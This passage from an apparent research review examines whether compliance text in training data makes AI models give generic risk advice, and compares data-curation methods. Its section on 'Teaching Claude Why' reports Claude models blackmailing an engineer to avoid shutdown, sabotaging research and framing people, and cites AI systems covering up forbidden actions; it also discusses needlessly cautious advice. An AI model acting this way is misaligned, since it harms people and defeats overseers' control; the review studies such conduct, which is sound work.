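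After identical post-training, the researchers would ask all three copies about the two wholesalers. If the compliance copy's recommendation changed much less between the two cases than that of the copy with unrelated text, the compliance text would have made the model less responsive to the decisive facts. If the compliance copy recommended a governance committee to both companies but its decision changed as much as the other copy's, the compliance text would have affected the style of the advice but not the decision.

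### Reasons, documents and cases like the test

The second important experiment, from Anthropic, used much more capable models. In earlier tests, Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional workplace dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several kinds of training material to prevent this. They measured the results with three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

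| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned conduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with more reasoning about ethics and values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More cases with such reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

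Training on ten thousand examples of an AI behaving well in nearly the same situation as the test made surprisingly little difference. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values worked far better. Another set was less like the test, because a user faced the dilemma and the model only had to give advice, but it worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth of the text.

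The advice examples also produced the best overall result on a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour. Training on cases like the test had raised the test score but had not reduced misconduct on that audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider this dangerous because it makes a problem harder to detect without removing it.

The quality of the answers evidently mattered more than their subject. Claude wrote a first answer to each request for advice about an ethical dilemma, then rewrote it using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned conduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

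Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents instead of conversations. Some documents discussed the constitution, and others were fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Training on both kinds reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller class of Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. These results agree with Tice and colleagues' main result and extend it to open-ended scenarios, where a model could do more than choose between two options.

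#### How far the results apply to compliance text

The comparison between actions and reasons did not clearly isolate the effect of reasons. To get better-reasoned answers, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote them, then removed the instructions before training. The most effective set told Claude to admit uncertainty, reject deception, keep to established rules and leave final decisions to humans. The answers may therefore have differed in what they recommended as well as in how fully they explained it.

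In one published sample, which resembles an answer key from a governance exam, an AI that could falsify performance data decides to "Document the situation transparently" and "Seek proper channels". That is good conduct for the AI, but the same steps may be needlessly cautious as advice to a shop whose refund agent lacks a signature. If a model carried the habit over from its own conduct to its advice, post-training could produce "document and escalate" without any influence from compliance text. The study can't show whether this happens, because it measured the conduct of models trained on advice, and answering this question would require measuring the advice models give.

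One guess from these results is that compliance text would have a wider effect if it explained its reasoning. Exam keys and checklists usually give an action with little reasoning. If they work like the bare examples of good behaviour, they might mainly affect answers to questions that look like exam questions. The OCC explains why a simple agent that moves money can be riskier than a sophisticated one that drafts documents, and that explanation might carry over to more cases.

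A model can also know a document well without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues worried that Claude might learn to recite the constitution and then ignore it. The experimental models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. This is reassuring, but some of the models had learned from many more documents than others, which could have improved recall and conduct separately. The researchers also got different answers when they asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Similarly, a model might explain what NIST recommends when asked, but not recommend it to a user who never mentioned NIST.

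#### Why other training may not carry over

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's reasons for the team's new priorities include cases where Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

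By then Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. But the two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over to three fictional scenarios and an audit, and warned that other scenarios might still produce harmful conduct. Lindsey was giving a general judgement based on experience with newer models, not reporting a controlled comparison.

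Poor generalisation would limit the influence of both compliance text and safety training. A model that had learned an exam's preferred answer might use it only in exams. A developer who trained a model to give specific advice about payment agents could not assume that it would be as specific about a hospital's triage software. Experiments would have to measure how far each effect generalises.

### Tracing templates to the corpus

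Retraining is expensive, so some researchers have traced a model's output back to its training data. An early example is *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). It examined OLMo-7B, an ancestor of Olmo 3 with public training data, and looked for repeated grammatical patterns instead of repeated words.

In the study, a template is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in a set of texts. "Conduct a risk assessment" and "bake a chocolate cake" would count as the same template because each consists of a verb, an article and two nouns. The study mostly used longer sequences of six words or punctuation marks.

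About 75% of the most frequent templates in OLMo's output were among the 50,000 most common six-part sequences in a sample of 10 billion tokens from its pretraining data, compared with 35% of the templates in text written by people. When OLMo summarised film reviews, about 97% of its summaries contained at least one template, and settings meant to vary the wording hardly changed that.

Shaib and colleagues also examined copies of the model saved during training. The first copy, saved after 4 billion tokens, was already much better at predicting text that matched the templates than other text. The model therefore learned the patterns early in pretraining, and later fine-tuning did not overwrite them.

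This is good evidence that the sentence templates a model uses most come from its corpus, but it reveals very little about the model's reasoning. A model could write "Conduct a risk assessment" to one wholesaler and "Check the bank details" to another, and both sentences could follow common templates even though the advice differed in substance. The study also didn't change the training data, so it showed that the output matched the corpus but not how the output would have changed with a different corpus.

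Hamilton and Mimno, whose models kept writing stories about lighthouses, later traced the stock words to particular documents in Olmo 3's post-training data. They found at least one of the words in 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in that data. These stories made up fewer than one in a million of the nearly 4 billion documents in total. They were unusually common in data meant to teach the model to follow instructions with several constraints, and made up about a fifth of the stories in one such set.

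Hamilton and Mimno found where the words were but did not remove those 3,053 stories and retrain the model, so *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) overstates the result when it describes this as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. They speculate that alignment training pushed models away from stories with adult content or copyrighted characters, leaving bland ones about lighthouse keepers as a safe choice.

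A similar process could favour generic advice. If post-training penalises answers that could embarrass the developer, such as a specific recommendation that turns out to be wrong, the model might learn to give a list of standard precautions instead, because such a list is seldom wrong. This could happen even if these lists were uncommon in the corpus. A search for compliance text would then find many matching documents but miss the cause, which is the penalty in post-training.

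A model's grammar seems to depend on the bulk of its pretraining data, whereas the story it writes by default may depend on a few thousand documents and how post-training treats them. The advice it gives by default could follow either pattern. Researchers who suspect that a particular set of documents shapes the advice could find out by removing those documents, repeating the relevant stage of training and asking the model for advice again.

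### How raters can strengthen a common answer

Raters who mildly prefer familiar answers may make a model's advice more conventional. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that preference training turns this mild preference into a strong one.

To measure the raters' preference for typical answers, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. The researchers measured how typical each answer was by the probability a base model gave to its text. More typical answers got higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no preference for typical answers.

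When two answers are equally correct, the more typical one may be better organised or easier to read, and a rater would be right to reward that. Part of the measured preference for typical answers could therefore be a preference for clear writing. The dataset also consists of general requests, not questions about AI risk.

The rest of the argument is mathematical. Preference training usually rewards a model for answers that raters like and penalises it for moving too far from the model it started as. *Verbalized Sampling* derives the result when raters favour typical text:

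chance of an answer ∝ (base model's chance)^γ × e^(quality ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

Here α is the weight that raters put on typicality, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". If raters don't favour typical text, α is zero and γ is 1. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which increases the advantage of answers that were already common.

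Suppose that a base model has two possible answers for the wholesaler, a generic list with a 70% chance and specific advice with a 30% chance, and that raters consider them equally good. (The figures are invented.)

| γ | Chance of the generic list after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 5 | 99% |

With γ at 2, for example, the chance of a generic list rises from 70% to 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%. The habit learned from the corpus gets stronger even though nobody decided that generic lists are better.

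The quality term can outweigh the specific advice's disadvantage only if raters notice that the advice is better. A rater who doesn't know that the bank can't recall a transfer may see little reason to prefer "phone the supplier on the number you already have" to "implement appropriate verification controls". The two answers then look equally good, and the rater picks the more familiar one. Raters with experience of payment fraud would probably produce a different model from the same corpus.

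On this account, the corpus and post-training both contribute, because raters amplify whatever the base model already tended to write. But the base model could have learned to write generic lists from other kinds of text, not just compliance text.

Zhang and colleagues offer a remedy that works without retraining. The user asks for several answers, each with its probability, instead of one. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The wholesaler could ask for five different recommendations in the same way. If one of the five was to keep the agent away from bank details, the model had relevant advice available that its default answer left out. The wholesaler would still have to decide which recommendation to follow.

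#### Which stage of post-training matters

Researchers disagree about which training stage reduces variety most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu that attributes most of the loss to preference training and found that training on example conversations preserved variety. After alignment, models gave answers that all had the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. This consistency can be desirable when a factual question has one right answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on examples could make output more or less varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

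Training on example conversations accounted for most of the added reassurance in Kumar and colleagues' study of personal advice. Such training can therefore change which kind of advice a model gives by default, even if preference training does more to narrow the range of advice. The study is the closest available comparison between a base model's advice and a finished assistant's, but nobody has published an equivalent for advice on AI risk.

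Olmo 3 would be a good model for this experiment. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* used 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, three stages each of a reasoning assistant and an ordinary one, and six versions trained from the base model directly with reinforcement learning. Researchers could ask all 13 about the two wholesalers and see when the generic list became the usual answer, and when the gap between the two cases grew or shrank. The base model would need a prompt it could continue, such as a forum post followed by the start of a reply. The prompt would affect the genre of the answer, so researchers should try several.

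The example conversations for the ordinary assistant included answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If Olmo 3 recommends a governance committee, it may have learned this from an older OpenAI model's answers, which reflected that model's corpus and raters. A search of Olmo 3's data could find those answers, but tracing the recommendation further back would require OpenAI's training data, which is not public.

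### Rules that protect the adviser

Anthropic's constitution, published in 2026, gives a different reason to worry about formulas in post-training. It argues that training a model to follow a rule even when it makes no sense may teach a broader lesson than the developer intended. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotional matters, even in the unusual cases where this would not help the person. A model trained this way might behave like someone who cares more about covering themselves than about the other person's needs, and carry that attitude into other subjects.

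In its constitution, Anthropic keeps a few firm prohibitions for the most serious dangers and relies on judgement for most other decisions. It keeps some rules because they make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to spot, and because they make it harder for a user to talk a model into something harmful.

The argument fits compliance advice fairly well. "Conduct an impact assessment and consult legal counsel" protects the adviser whatever happens. If the refund agent goes wrong, the adviser recommended an assessment, and if the launch is late and the shop loses business, few people will blame the adviser. Human consultants are tempted to give this kind of advice to protect their careers. A model has no career, but it may have learned the habit from people who did, or from raters who marked cautious answers as safer.

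This argument is still speculative, and the experiments only make it more plausible. Kutasov and colleagues found that models generalised less well from bare examples of correct behaviour than from examples that included good reasoning, but they didn't test whether a rigid rule makes a model self-protective. Tice and colleagues cite research in which training on narrowly unsafe data made models misbehave much more broadly, so a small set of examples can affect behaviour on unrelated subjects. However, that research concerned harmful behaviour, which is much more serious than recommending an unnecessary impact assessment.

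A direct test would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could train one copy of a model to recommend an impact assessment for every AI system, even an agent that can refund no more than €20. They could train a second copy to recommend an assessment only when the facts call for one, and to explain why. Then they would ask both copies about subjects unrelated to AI or compliance. If the first copy recommended a doctor more often for minor injuries such as paper cuts, that would be some evidence for the concern raised in the constitution.

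## Data curation: filtering, reweighting and adding documents

A developer who suspected that compliance text was making a model's advice worse could remove some of it, give it less weight, label its sources, rewrite it or add better material. Researchers have tested all of these methods, but not on compliance text. Their experiments are relevant to the first two steps of the claim because they changed what was in a corpus and then measured what a model learned from it, mostly with multiple-choice tests. None measured advice on AI risk, so the third and fourth steps are untested and any prediction about compliance text is an extrapolation.

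### Filtering

The best evidence that filtering can work comes from biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the same as Tice and colleagues' models. The full version of the filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. Software searched every page for these terms and flagged the pages that contained at least two.
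2. A small classifier read the flagged pages and decided which to remove. It had learned from about 198,000 labelled documents.

The keyword search flagged 8.4% of the pretraining pages, and the researchers removed them all without using the classifier. For midtraining, they tried filtering with the keywords alone, which removed 9.4% of the documents, and with the classifier added, which removed 5.0%. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used for training, although the whole filtering run took 80 H100 chips a day and a half.

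The filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous material when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects. They still lacked the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the unwanted text, whereas models whose developers had tried to suppress it after pretraining regained it far sooner.

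The filter looked less effective on ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because models can use clues in the options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, where random guessing would score 25%. A model could pass a governance exam in a similar way, so a developer who filtered out compliance text would need open-ended questions to check whether the filter worked.

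There is reason to expect less from a filter for compliance text. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works better on precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, than on general tendencies. They cite other studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Recommending a governance committee to everyone is a general tendency, and a model that had never read NIST's framework could still learn to list standard precautions from fire-safety leaflets. But the distinction between knowledge and tendencies may not be strict, since filtering also reduced misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

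The other reason is that a filter doesn't control what text a model is given after training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A company that connects a filtered model to web search or to its own policy manual would give it compliance text again, and retrieved standards may have made the forestry risk assessment so generic.

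#### What a filter removes by mistake

Suppose that 0.5% of a million pages are unwanted, and that a filter catches 95% of these but also wrongly removes 2% of the other pages. (The figures are invented.)

| | Unwanted pages | Other pages |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 5,000 | 995,000 |
| Removed | 4,750 | 19,900 |
| Kept | 250 | 975,100 |

The filter discards about four good pages for every unwanted one, even though both of its error rates are low, because good pages far outnumber unwanted ones. If a second check restored 90% of the discarded good pages and 10% of the discarded unwanted ones, the two steps together would remove 4,275 unwanted pages and only 1,990 good ones.

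A filter makes most of its mistakes on pages that resemble its target, so losing 2% of the good pages this way can do more harm than losing a random 2%, which would hardly matter. A filter for compliance text is likely to remove incident reports and engineers' discussions of AI deployments by mistake, because they also use words like "risk", "control" and "oversight". If the million pages included 10,000 of these and the filter removed 60% of them, the model would lose 6,000 of the pages most likely to teach it specific advice, and the filter's overall error rate could still be 2%.

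Removing standards could also worsen gaps that models already have. In the certification tests by Keppler and colleagues, only one of 45 models passed on the industrial security standard. A company that has to comply with a standard needs a model that can describe the standard's requirements. A filter that removed the OCC's framework would also remove its explanation of why a simple agent that moves money can be dangerous.

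A narrower filter for exam dumps would be easier to justify, because they are easy to recognise by their format, contain some wrong answers, and offer little advice about particular systems. Godey and colleagues found that some quality classifiers favour exam questions much more than others do, so a developer could also reduce the share of these questions just by changing its classifier.

### Removing near-copies and test items

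Developers remove duplicate pages for reasons unrelated to compliance text. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a corpus translated into 36 languages, cites earlier work in which removing duplicates reduced memorisation and produced better models. Software can find exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each page and looking for matches. It can find near-copies by checking how many short runs of words two pages share. A third method compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so it can match pages that say similar things in different words.

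The first two methods would probably leave most compliance text in place. If a hundred consultancies each write their own summary of ISO/IEC 42001, the summaries may share few phrases even if they all recommend the same things. Comparing embeddings might catch them, but it could also remove useful documents. Two case studies of payment agents that differ only in whether the bank can recall a transfer would have very similar embeddings. Deleting one as a duplicate would remove the comparison that teaches a model why that difference matters.

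Removing test items is a separate job, meant to keep benchmark scores honest. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training corpus, gives a typical procedure:

1. Convert the benchmark's text to lower case and drop very common words such as "the".
2. List every run of 13 remaining words, leaving out standard exam instructions and other boilerplate.
3. Drop any run that also occurs in the benchmark's own practice questions.
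4. Search the training data for the runs that are left.

This search can miss short questions. "What is the main purpose of an AI impact assessment?" has only about five words left after the first step, so it could match only as part of a longer run that included its answer options. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the search also misses reworded questions.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more thorough method. The developers compared their post-training data with 30 benchmarks, using embeddings and another similarity measure to find possible matches and a language model to check them. The 20,671 training examples they removed were about 0.09% of the total but matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions.

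None of this would remove AIGP questions unless the developer listed the AIGP as a test to protect. Even then, the model's advice might not change much. *MultiSynt/MT* reports a controlled comparison of training on data with and without the benchmark matches, and neither version did consistently better. It searched for matching text, so translated or reworded items may have remained in both versions. Still, removing test questions seems more useful for measuring what a model knows than for changing how it reasons.

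### Changing the mix of topics and formats

A developer can reduce a category's share of the training data without deleting it entirely. Wettig and colleagues used their 24 topics and 24 formats to find a better mix for two benchmarks, MMLU and the common-sense test HellaSwag. They trained 512 very small models on random mixes and measured how much probability each assigned to the correct answers. They used these results to predict the best mix, then trained a model with about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens of it.

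| Training data | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| Original mix | 51.6% |
| Tuned mix | 54.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter and tuned mix | 56.2% |
| DCLM filter | 55.1% |
| DCLM filter and tuned mix | 56.1% |

The tuned mix worked about as well as a good quality filter, and using both worked better than either alone. The 512 small runs took about 360 chip-hours, roughly as much compute as two of the larger runs. Wettig and colleagues warn that predictions from such small models are noisy and may not hold for larger models.

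The best mix depended heavily on the test. The figures below are the factors by which each category's share changed:

| Category | Tuned for MMLU | Tuned for HellaSwag | Tuned for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic Writing | 6.2 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| Tutorial | 1.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Q&A Forum | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Knowledge Article | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| FAQ | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Education & Jobs | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
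| Finance & Business | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Product Page | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| News (Org.) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The table only partly supports the idea that tuning a mix to exam-style benchmarks adds exam-style text. Tuning for MMLU tripled the share of question-and-answer forums, but left FAQ pages unchanged and slightly reduced Education & Jobs, the topic that includes certification. The extra forum pages might even help, since people who post there often describe a particular problem and get an answer. Tuning for both tests halved the share of product pages and cut company and agency news by four-fifths, so the resulting mix probably contained less vendor marketing.

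Compliance text has no category of its own, so a developer would need a separate classifier to control its share precisely. That classifier would make the same kinds of mistakes as a filter, but halving a good page's weight does less damage than deleting the page.

The standard phrase might remain the most likely continuation even if its weight is cut sharply. Suppose again that "conduct a risk assessment" follows "Before deploying an AI system, organisations should" in 70% of cases. If the developer halves the weight of the pages containing that phrase, its share falls to 54% (35 ÷ 65). At a quarter of the original weight, its share is 37%, which would probably still be the largest because the other 63% is divided among many different wordings. Reweighting could make the phrase less dominant without teaching the model when to depart from it.

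### Labelling sources

In ordinary pretraining, a model may train on a vendor's whitepaper and an accident report with no label showing where either came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They left the labels out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

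A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. A model trained the ordinary way needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. Adding the labels takes almost no extra work, because web crawls already record the addresses.

The labels also let users influence the answers. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the web address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with 4chan's, a forum known for offensive posts. By extension, a prompt that began with an accident investigator's web address might get more specific advice than one that began with a vendor's. But Gao and colleagues did not study what happens after post-training, so a finished assistant might respond much less to the address.

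The gain in efficiency seems to come mainly from knowing which pages belong together, since random codes worked as well as the real addresses as long as each site kept its own code. It therefore doesn't show that the model learned which sites to believe. Endings such as ".org" gave a smaller gain than full domains, and *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only detailed labels sped up training, so a single label for all vendors might be too coarse to help. Labels can also make models worse at some tasks. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels made models worse at identifying the kind of text from a short passage, which could matter here because many people ask for advice in a sentence or two.

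#### Learning which sources to rely on

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, directly tested the effect of a source's reliability. They gave famous people made-up names and trained a model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra". A random string at the start of each statement marked which of two sources it came from. The training data also contained questions and answers about the named people, which always agreed with one source's statements and always contradicted the other's.

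The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, this time without any questions that could reveal which were true. The model made more use of the new statements from the source that had been reliable before. The difference was small but consistent, and it was stronger in larger models.

A model could learn to discount vendors' claims in the same way only if its corpus included text that contradicts them. If a vendor's page promises that a product blocks every forged invoice, but incident reports describe forged invoices that got through, the model might learn to rely less on that vendor. But most compliance text makes no claim that an incident could disprove. "Organisations should conduct a risk assessment" is hardly ever false, and thousands of other pages recommend the same thing, so a model could learn that its source is reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues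 raise a similar worry about conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings, which can seem well supported because so many pages repeat them.

A source's label can also outweigh whether its statements are true. When the trusted source was right 95% of the time, the model learned that source's false statements more strongly than the other source's true ones. A model trained to treat regulators as reliable and vendors as unreliable might learn a regulator's outdated advice but not a vendor's accurate warning about its own product.

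Current evidence suggests that finished models are poor at weighing the reliability of sources. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news site gave a different figure, and asked again. The site's reliability had almost no bearing on how far the models changed their answers. Its popularity mattered about twice as much, but still only a little. Newer and larger models were no better at judging reliability, but asking a model to rate the source before answering helped. If the result extends to vendors, a famous company's whitepaper might influence a model more than a careful report from an obscure laboratory.

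Telling a model outright that a source is useless may not be enough either. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt said the predictor was right 0% of the time, which should have ruled that answer out. *The SMeL Test* (2025) suggests that more capable models trained with source labels might learn to judge sources better. Nobody appears to have tested this on commercial claims.

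### Rewriting web pages

Developers now use models to rewrite large amounts of web text before training on it. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common approaches. One turns a page into clear, well-organised prose like Wikipedia's, and the other turns it into questions and answers.

In the most detailed comparison, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had small models rewrite web pages in various formats, then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on equal amounts of rewritten and original text. Mathematics problems, tables, FAQs and tutorials all produced higher average scores than DCLM's unaltered web pages. Rewriting also took little compute, about 30 chip-hours per billion tokens with the best small model.

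FAQs, tables and numbered steps have a drawback for advice because compliance text uses them too. A developer who rewrote the whole web in these formats might teach a model to lay out every answer like a framework document, even if the corpus contained no framework documents. The rewritten text improved factual knowledge and reading comprehension but lowered scores on two tests of everyday reasoning. Niklaus and colleagues caution that part of the overall gain may come from text that resembles the benchmarks.

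They also found that a rewriting model can introduce its own repetitive patterns. Qwen 3, which followed the formatting instructions perfectly in one sample, began 7,619 of 10,000 mathematics problems with "Problem:". SmolLM2 left many solutions incomplete but used 1,897 different openings, and models trained on its untidier text performed better. A developer who rewrote checklists in a fixed "risk, control, owner" format could therefore make each page look better but the training data as a whole more repetitive.

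Rewriting documents can also remove useful details. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that a small German-English model trained on rewritten versions of poor pages did as well as one trained on better originals. The rewriting prompt encouraged shorter text, which probably removed repetitive, colloquial and "noneducational" passages. Removing them makes sense for a textbook, but an engineer's most useful remark about a payment agent may be colloquial, such as a complaint that it pays anyone who sends a PDF with the right logo.

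*RePro* (2025) tries to limit such losses by training the rewriting model with rewards for keeping the original's meaning and structure as well as for improving its quality. This probably prevents large changes, but it could miss small ones that matter. For example, changing "phone the supplier on the old number" to "phone the supplier on the new number" replaces only one word, but it could connect the caller to a fraudster who provided the new number. Anyone who rewrites incident reports for training should check names, amounts and instructions against the original.

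### Adding worked cases

Adding documents avoids the hardest part of filtering, which is deciding what to remove. A model can still learn the NIST and ISO standards while also learning how experts decide what matters in a particular case. Experiments on models' conduct support this approach. Tice and colleagues found that adding examples had more effect than filtering, and Kutasov and colleagues found that examples with good reasons had more effect than examples without reasons. Neither group measured advice about deploying AI.

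A useful added document might explain how a forged invoice reached a payment agent, why the agent paid it and which control would have stopped it. It would also explain why a popular control, such as a monthly log review, would have failed by finding the payment weeks after the money had gone. The document could then change one fact, such as which accounts the bank will pay, and explain how the recommendation changes.

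Incident reports alone would give a model a biased picture, because people seldom write reports about deployments that went well. A model trained only on failures might learn to advise against deploying any agent. The added cases should include some where going ahead was the right decision and some where the standard checklist was what the company needed.

Adding documents can fail if they are badly made. O'Brien and colleagues also added false documents about biology during midtraining, hoping to make their filtered models know even less about the subject. The documents had no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that the documents did not give a consistent false account, because a model had rewritten each one separately, and that they made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess answers. Thousands of separately generated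 incident analyses could be similarly inconsistent if one recommended a control that another called useless, without explaining how the cases differed.

The main expense is expert time. Kutasov and colleagues got good results with about 3 million tokens of advice. Roughly 1,100 incident analyses of 2,000 words each would provide that much text. If each analysis took a day, one expert would need about five years to write them all. It would be cheaper to have experts write a few hundred cases, have a model draft versions with one fact changed, and pay experts to check whether the recommendation should change too.

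### What developers disclose

Little is known about whether companies already do any of this for compliance text. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text from their pretraining data, but that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a closed model gives generic advice because of its web data, its filters or something the developer added.

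Some open developers publish much more. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models and releases their pretraining data, intermediate versions and the code that prepared the data. Four of the models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and the project's pipelines produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining. The developers chose the data mix based on the benchmark scores they predicted for full-sized models, so benchmarks influence training data beyond small experiments.

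That release would let researchers count compliance text in both the web pages and the synthetic text used to train a recent model. They could also check whether the synthetic text contains more stock phrases than the pages it came from, and then ask the model's intermediate versions the two wholesalers' questions.

### Comparing the responses

| Response | Main cost | Strength of the evidence | Likely side effects |
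|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Labelled examples and a pass over the corpus | Strong for precise facts, mixed for tendencies | Loses standards and incident reports that resemble compliance text |
| Removing near-copies and test items | Modest, but higher with embeddings and a model as judge | Good for cleaner tests, none for better advice | May delete paired cases that differ in one important fact |
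| Reweighting | Hundreds of small training runs | Good for benchmark scores in small models | Changes many unrelated subjects |
| Labelling sources | Almost none | Good for efficiency, weak for judging reliability | May teach a model to trust whatever many sites repeat |
| Rewriting | About 30 chip-hours per billion tokens with a small model | Good for benchmark scores | Spreads FAQ and table formats and loses detail |
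| Adding worked cases | Expert time | Promising for models' conduct, untested for advice on AI risk | Too much caution if the cases are all failures |

Adding worked cases looks like the best first experiment, because it targets the missing skill and leaves useful standards in the corpus. A developer could add them in midtraining, without repeating all of pretraining. A narrow filter for exam dumps would be a sensible second choice. Researchers could test the two together by training four copies of a base model: one with the cases, one with the filter, one with both and one with neither. The filter would have to apply to the same stage of training as the cases, since it could not undo what the base model had already learned.
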